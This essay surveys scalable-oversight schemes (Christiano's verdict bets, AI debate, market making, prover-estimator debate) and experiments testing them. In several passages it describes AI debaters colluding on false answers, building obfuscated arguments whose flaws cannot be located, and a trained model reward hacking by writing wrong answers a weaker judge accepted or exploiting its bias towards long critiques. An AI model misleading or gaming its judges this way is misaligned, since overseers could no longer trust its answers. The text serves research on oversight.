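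This experiment shows that people can sometimes predict a judge's conclusions on difficult questions, but it was small and had only one judge. In two earlier trials with about a tenth of the effort, the forecasts were poor. Asking the 19 forecasters about a claim took about 20% more resources than asking Van Nostrand, and produced a little less than three-quarters as much benefit per unit of resources. Most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim, so a smaller group might have achieved most of it with fewer resources.

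Van Nostrand also read the forecasters' comments before ruling. The organisers had removed the predictions and opinions, but the sources and reasoning could still have moved her towards the forecasters' conclusions. In Christiano's scheme the arguers are supposed to influence the judge, but they take opposite sides and bet their own points, whereas these forecasters had no side to defend. The experiment also had no sub-claims. Lagerros, Gooen and colleagues chose cases at random, while Judy would hear those with a large enough gap. Random selection has the advantage that nobody needs to know how long a hearing will take before deciding whether to hold one.

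### When both arguers mislead the judge

In the comments on the essay, cousin_it argued that the scheme works best for yes-or-no questions. With more possible answers, Alice and Bob can cooperate to mislead Judy, which cousin_it found especially frightening if they were AIs. To prevent this, Judy would need a way to check a malicious expert's work herself, but the scheme only helps her choose between two experts.

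If Alice says yes and Bob says no, one of them must be defending the truth. But suppose the true number of trees is three trillion, and Alice wants Judy to believe one trillion while Bob wants her to believe two. They will argue about whose figure is right, and nobody will defend the correct one. If they agree to support the same false figure, there will be no gap between them. Judy will see odds that have cleared, just as if two honest experts had agreed, and she won't hold a hearing.

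Christiano replied that the scheme works if one of the experts argues for the truth. He pointed out that a yes-or-no question has the same problem if both experts want Judy to say yes, and agreed that when there are more answers than experts, an expert is less likely to happen to support the right one. He wrote that the scheme generally relies on at least some experts wanting to defend the truth for its own sake. *opML* similarly assumes that at least one party to each dispute is honest.

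Letting more people bet makes it more likely that someone will object. Hanson's markets allow questions with several possible answers and are open to any bettor. In the comments on Christiano's essay, Sebastian Marshall similarly suggested that people state their confidence in each premise and let anyone who disagrees bet against them. If Alice and Bob both gave false figures, an outsider able to convince Judy could then profit by betting on the true one. With attention points, the outsider would also need some of Judy's minutes to bet with.

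Random checks would help only if Judy could do her own research, as Van Nostrand did. If she heard only from Alice and Bob, a hearing would just give them another chance to mislead her.

### What the essay leaves open

Christiano offers several ways to estimate the length of a hearing but doesn't choose between them. He says the estimate should probably leave out time spent on disputes about sub-claims, because Judy gets paid separately for those. Hanson's procedure doesn't need one accurate estimate at the start. His judges can receive their fee in instalments, and after each one they can postpone the verdict or ask for a larger instalment next time.

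Christiano also doesn't specify how Judy should divide the points between the arguers, or what the points are worth after the argument. If leftover points are worthless, someone who is losing has nothing to lose by betting them all on the last claim, however weak. Judy could let people keep their points for later disputes, but then someone who was lucky in one argument would start the next with more of Judy's time.

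## How the idea compares with AI debate and later schemes

Researchers have since proposed several other ways for a person to judge AI systems that know more than she does. Some closely resemble verdict bets, and Christiano helped develop a few, but they may not have grown out of his essay. The schemes differ from verdict bets mainly in who predicts the judge, who chooses what she examines, and what earns a reward.

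### AI debate

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei introduced AI debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems defend different answers to a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards one system at the other's expense. Neither has to state odds, though each benefits from predicting what will convince the judge. The debaters also choose what the judge looks at. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one AI writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer objects to one function, then to one step in that function, and finally to a claim about which version of a library is in use. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

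As in debate, Judy follows one path through the tree-counting argument, down to a single hill. But she can skip the hearing when the odds clear the market. Debaters don't give odds, so the human has to judge the end of every debate used in training.

In 2019 a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of the AIs. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* debates on tricky physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One expert defended the right answer and another a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them, because the dishonest expert could dodge questions and change the subject.

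The team then tried a stricter format. In each round, both debaters make a few short claims and object to each other's. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. After a challenge, the next round may be about that objection alone, and whoever wins the last round wins the whole debate. Conceding resembles refusing a verdict bet, since the judge should then assume that she herself would probably have accepted the objection. Challenging is a bigger gamble than most verdict bets, because the debater may stake the whole debate on one objection. In Christiano's scheme, Alice and Bob could instead bet a few attention points on it, at odds that reflect how sure they are.

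Narrowing the dispute made ambiguity a serious problem. One debater argued that when the air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The ice alone does displace more than before, but the ice and air together don't. The debater could switch between these meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked. Christiano's rule that Judy reads each claim as she would have at the start wouldn't help much if she had no clear idea of displacement then. The OpenAI team used cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, which doesn't know which step is under attack, and show the judge any contradiction. People can't be copied, so the human debaters needed substitutes, such as going back and replaying the debate after an unexpected answer.

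### Flaws that nobody can find

The same experiments ran into a harder problem, which cross-examination doesn't solve. A dishonest debater can make what researchers call an obfuscated argument, one so large that the opponent knows it contains a mistake but can't say where. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. A computer can quickly show that a very large number isn't prime without finding its factors, and finding them may be practically impossible. Suppose Alice says that such a number is prime. She divides the possible factors into 16 ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. One of these claims is false, but as far as either she or Bob can tell, it could equally well be any of them. Bob could explain the quick test to Judy, but Alice can reply that his proof must contain a mistake somewhere, and Bob can't be any more specific about the mistake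 in her argument.

Barnes and Christiano later found that the problem in the primes example also arose in human debates about physics. Dishonest debaters could often construct similar arguments, and the researchers saw no general way to tell them apart from long honest ones.

Verdict bets have the same trouble, because Bob doesn't know which sub-claim to bet against. He and Alice both think each of the 16 claims has a 15/16 chance of being true. If they expect Judy to be right about any claim she examines, they will agree on the odds for all 16 and she will hold no hearing. If she then treats the claims as independent and multiplies the odds, she will give the whole argument a 36% chance of being right, even though both arguers know it is wrong. Bob can also bet against the main claim, but that bet depends on what Judy would conclude after a hearing, and she may not find the flaw either.

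Long odds would help a little. Suppose Judy checks one of the 16 claims at random, and Alice has to bet $20 against Bob's $1 that it is true. If Alice knows that every claim is true, she expects to win $1. If one is false, she expects to lose about 31 cents, so she should refuse. But this only works if Judy is reliable. Suppose she misjudges 5% of the claims she checks, and the argument has 1,000 claims. She will reject a randomly chosen claim 5% of the time if they are all true and 5.09% of the time if one is false, so Alice's odds would be almost the same.

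### Market making

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) divides the roles differently. One model predicts what a human will believe at the end of the process and is rewarded for accuracy. A second model looks for the argument that will change this prediction most and is rewarded for how far each argument moves it. The first model then makes a new prediction, and the cycle repeats until no argument changes it. After training, the developers keep the first model and discard the second.

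Christiano's odds come from two people who each want to win, while Hubinger's come from a model that isn't defending a side. Two experts could mislead a judge by defending different false answers if neither had a reason to mention the right one. This is harder in Hubinger's scheme, where the arguer has an incentive to present the case for the right answer if it would change the prediction. Hubinger still thinks the process could settle on a falsehood if people find the false arguments more convincing than the true ones.

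Katja Grace had earlier suggested buying the truth from a liar by paying whenever the liar's information changes your mind. According to Hubinger, Christiano considered this scheme and gave up on it, because a seller who plans ahead will split the information into small pieces to collect more money. Suppose the buyer pays for each percentage point that her belief moves. A seller with facts on both sides can move her from 50% to 70%, back to 50% and up to 70% again, and earn three times as much as by moving her to 70% once. Hubinger's solution is to train an arguer that cares only about the reward for its current argument. The developers would have to verify that it does, which he expects to be easier than some of the checks that debate requires.

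Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued in the comments on Hubinger's post that market making is less efficient than debate. Suppose a human has to find the sum of 1,024 numbers, and each argument can only add two numbers. In a debate, one side can claim a total for each half of the list. If the overall total is wrong, the opponent can find the error in about ten steps by repeatedly choosing the half that contains it. In market making, the human has no reason to trust a claim about half the list, so she needs to see about 1,000 additions.

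Hubinger replied that arguments could cite the predictor's own answers. If the predictor is right about single numbers, the arguer can use those answers to correct any wrong sum of two numbers. Once the sums of two are right, the arguer can use those to correct the sums of four, and so on up to 1,024. By the end of training, the predictor should give the right total immediately, because any other answer would leave the arguer something to correct.

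Shah answered that this works because each sum depends on shorter ones. In other arguments, two claims can support each other. The arguer might defend 8 − 5 = 2 by citing the predictor's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and defend 2 + 5 = 8 by citing its answer that 8 − 5 = 2. A human would notice the circularity, but perhaps not if the equations were much longer. Shah thought debate was less vulnerable because the judge sees a whole path through the argument and the opponent can point out a circle if it is short enough.

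The same thing could happen to Christiano's sub-claims, which he says don't have to form a tree. Suppose Alice argues that there are three trillion trees because satellite images miss most of them, and that the images miss most because there are three trillion. If Judy relies on the odds for one claim when she judges the other, people betting on her verdict have reason to expect her to accept both. High odds on each claim then justify high odds on the other, without any outside evidence. Bob could pay for a hearing and point out the circle, but each hearing might cover only a small part of a long circle.

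Another commenter suggested making debaters give up part of their score to take a disputed claim further. A debater whose claim rests on something the judge can eventually check will recover those points, while one who argues in a circle will keep losing points without reaching anything the judge can check. If neither debater gives up points, the judge should ignore claims that have only circular support. Barnes and Christiano included a similar deduction in their later debate rules. Hearings already use up attention points, but adopting the commenter's rule would also change what Judy does without a hearing. The odds can clear while Alice and Bob still disagree about whether a claim is true, and Judy would then give that claim no weight until someone gave up points to defend it.

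*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extends market making from forecasts to decisions and describes a case in which it fails. One piece of information correctly shows that an option is better. A second, cheap to provide, makes the first look wrong. A third would restore the right conclusion but costs 100 times what the decision is worth. Nobody will pay for the third, so nobody offers the first. Alice would have the same problem with a verdict bet if defending her answer cost more than she could win.

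Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried market making with existing language models on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. The Qwen models' final answers were on average six to ten percentage points more accurate than their first, depending on the question set. OpenAI's models gained less than three points on four of the sets and lost one point on the fifth. The results suggest that some models improve when a copy argues with them, but they are only weak evidence for Hubinger's scheme, in which a model has to predict what a person will end up believing. The experiment had no human judge. The predictor gave its own opinion, which the researchers compared with an answer key. They also used the same model in both roles and assumed that both sides acted in good faith.

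### Prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presents a form of debate designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. Of these schemes, it is the closest to verdict bets, because one side has to put probabilities on the other's sub-claims. Alice, the prover, answers a question and breaks her argument into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She then breaks that sub-claim down, and they repeat the process until they reach a claim simple enough for a human to judge.

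In the 2026 version, Alice's reward depends on how inconsistent Bob is. Suppose he gives a claim a 20% chance and she says this is too low. If his probabilities for her sub-claims imply a 70% chance, she gains half a point on average and he loses half a point. If she had said "too high", she would have lost half a point. In the last round, the human's ruling replaces Bob's implied probability. The rewards also grow each round. If Bob lies about the main claim, either his own estimates or the human will eventually contradict him, and an honest Alice will win back more than she has lost.

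In the prime number example, Bob no longer has to find the false claim among the 16, as he did with verdict bets. He can give each claim a 15/16 chance of being true and add that exactly one is false, which is consistent with giving the main claim no chance at all. Alice has to find a wrong probability, but she can't tell which are too high or too low, so she can't expect to profit from picking one.

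However, Bob can also defeat some true arguments. If a conclusion depends on all 16 claims, a small doubt about each is enough to defeat it. Alice therefore needs a stable argument. An argument is *ρ*-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong whenever each sub-claim's answer has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong. Suppose Alice claims that most studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, Bob would have to discredit a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones. If he picks that quarter at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the majority always flips, so *ρ* is 4. When all 16 claims have to be true, one error in a randomly chosen claim always overturns the conclusion. Each claim then has only a 1/16 chance of being wrong, so *ρ* is 16.

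Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice is honest, has a stable argument and can answer every question that comes up in it, she can expect a reward of at least 1/*ρ* to the power *d* + 1, where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. They also prove that if she is dishonest, Bob can hold her average reward below that, and close to zero if her answers are always wrong. He can do this even if her argument is unstable or obfuscated, without using much more computing power than she does. Instability may therefore make a true argument fail but shouldn't help a false one succeed.

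However, the difference between an honest and a dishonest reward can be very small. With *ρ* = 4 and five levels, the honest Alice's guaranteed reward is 1/4,096 of a point, while the last round alone can be worth a whole point. The limit on Bob's computing also includes a factor of 2 to the power 3*q*, where *q* is the number of sub-claims at each step. The factor is 512 for three sub-claims and about 280 trillion for 16, so Alice has to divide a large argument into a few pieces at a time. Brown-Cohen and Irving thought the biggest empirical question was how to design a training setup that works.

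The original proof also contained an error. Its definition of stability used the probability of each sub-claim given the answers to others, which made the main theorem wrong. The revision of July 2026 uses each sub-claim's overall probability instead. Three of the paper's authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the mistake.

Beth Barnes, one of the researchers behind the OpenAI experiments, commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post before the correction. She admired the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, since the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. The protocol rules out any argument in which errors can build up, including a proof that needs every step to be right. Barnes thought it was easy to find things that experts know but can't support with a short, stable argument, though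 she acknowledged that such cases might be rare. She hoped for a protocol that could identify cases where the debaters would have noticed any flaw.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, offer a simpler protocol in which Bob doesn't estimate probabilities. He either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a sub-claim at random to examine further. In the drug example, if Alice is lying about the majority, at least a quarter of the studies she calls favourable aren't, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one. If the same is true at every level, his chance of catching her over five levels may be as low as 1 in 1,024, and they would have to repeat the debate thousands of times to be confident of the result.

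The new protocol makes honesty the best strategy on every question, whereas the earlier guarantee against a dishonest Alice held only on average. But Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use the human's judgement only by asking her questions. When an argument needs every step to be right, the number of checks grows as fast as the total number of claims. Barnes's concern therefore applies to more than one design.

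### Does the truth win?

All of these schemes depend on the human reaching the right answer at some point. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate helps people do this. Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. Before and after reading a debate, people judged which of two statements was true. About half of these judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, which could be right or wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

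Hearing both sides helped, but 57.6% accuracy is not much better than a coin toss. If Judy were only this reliable and Alice were 95% sure of the facts, Alice should give herself about a 57% chance of winning. Judy could give more weight to verdicts she felt sure of, since judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. The debates were short, with three turns of at most 100 words for each side, and the debaters couldn't break their arguments down as Alice and Bob can. AI judges benefited less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79%, though not by a statistically significant amount.

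Training can also teach debaters to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. When the researchers also trained it to criticise solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. In early trials, however, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words.

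Betting on the verdict wouldn't remove this kind of bias. If both arguers know that long objections sway Judy, the odds they settle on will accurately predict her verdict, even though it is wrong.

Cooperation may work better than competition. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), AI models worked together to find the source of their disagreement and either reached a consensus or isolated the point that divided them. Less expert models then judged the answers correctly 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. When Alice and Bob discuss their dispute, by contrast, they seek agreement only on what Judy would decide.
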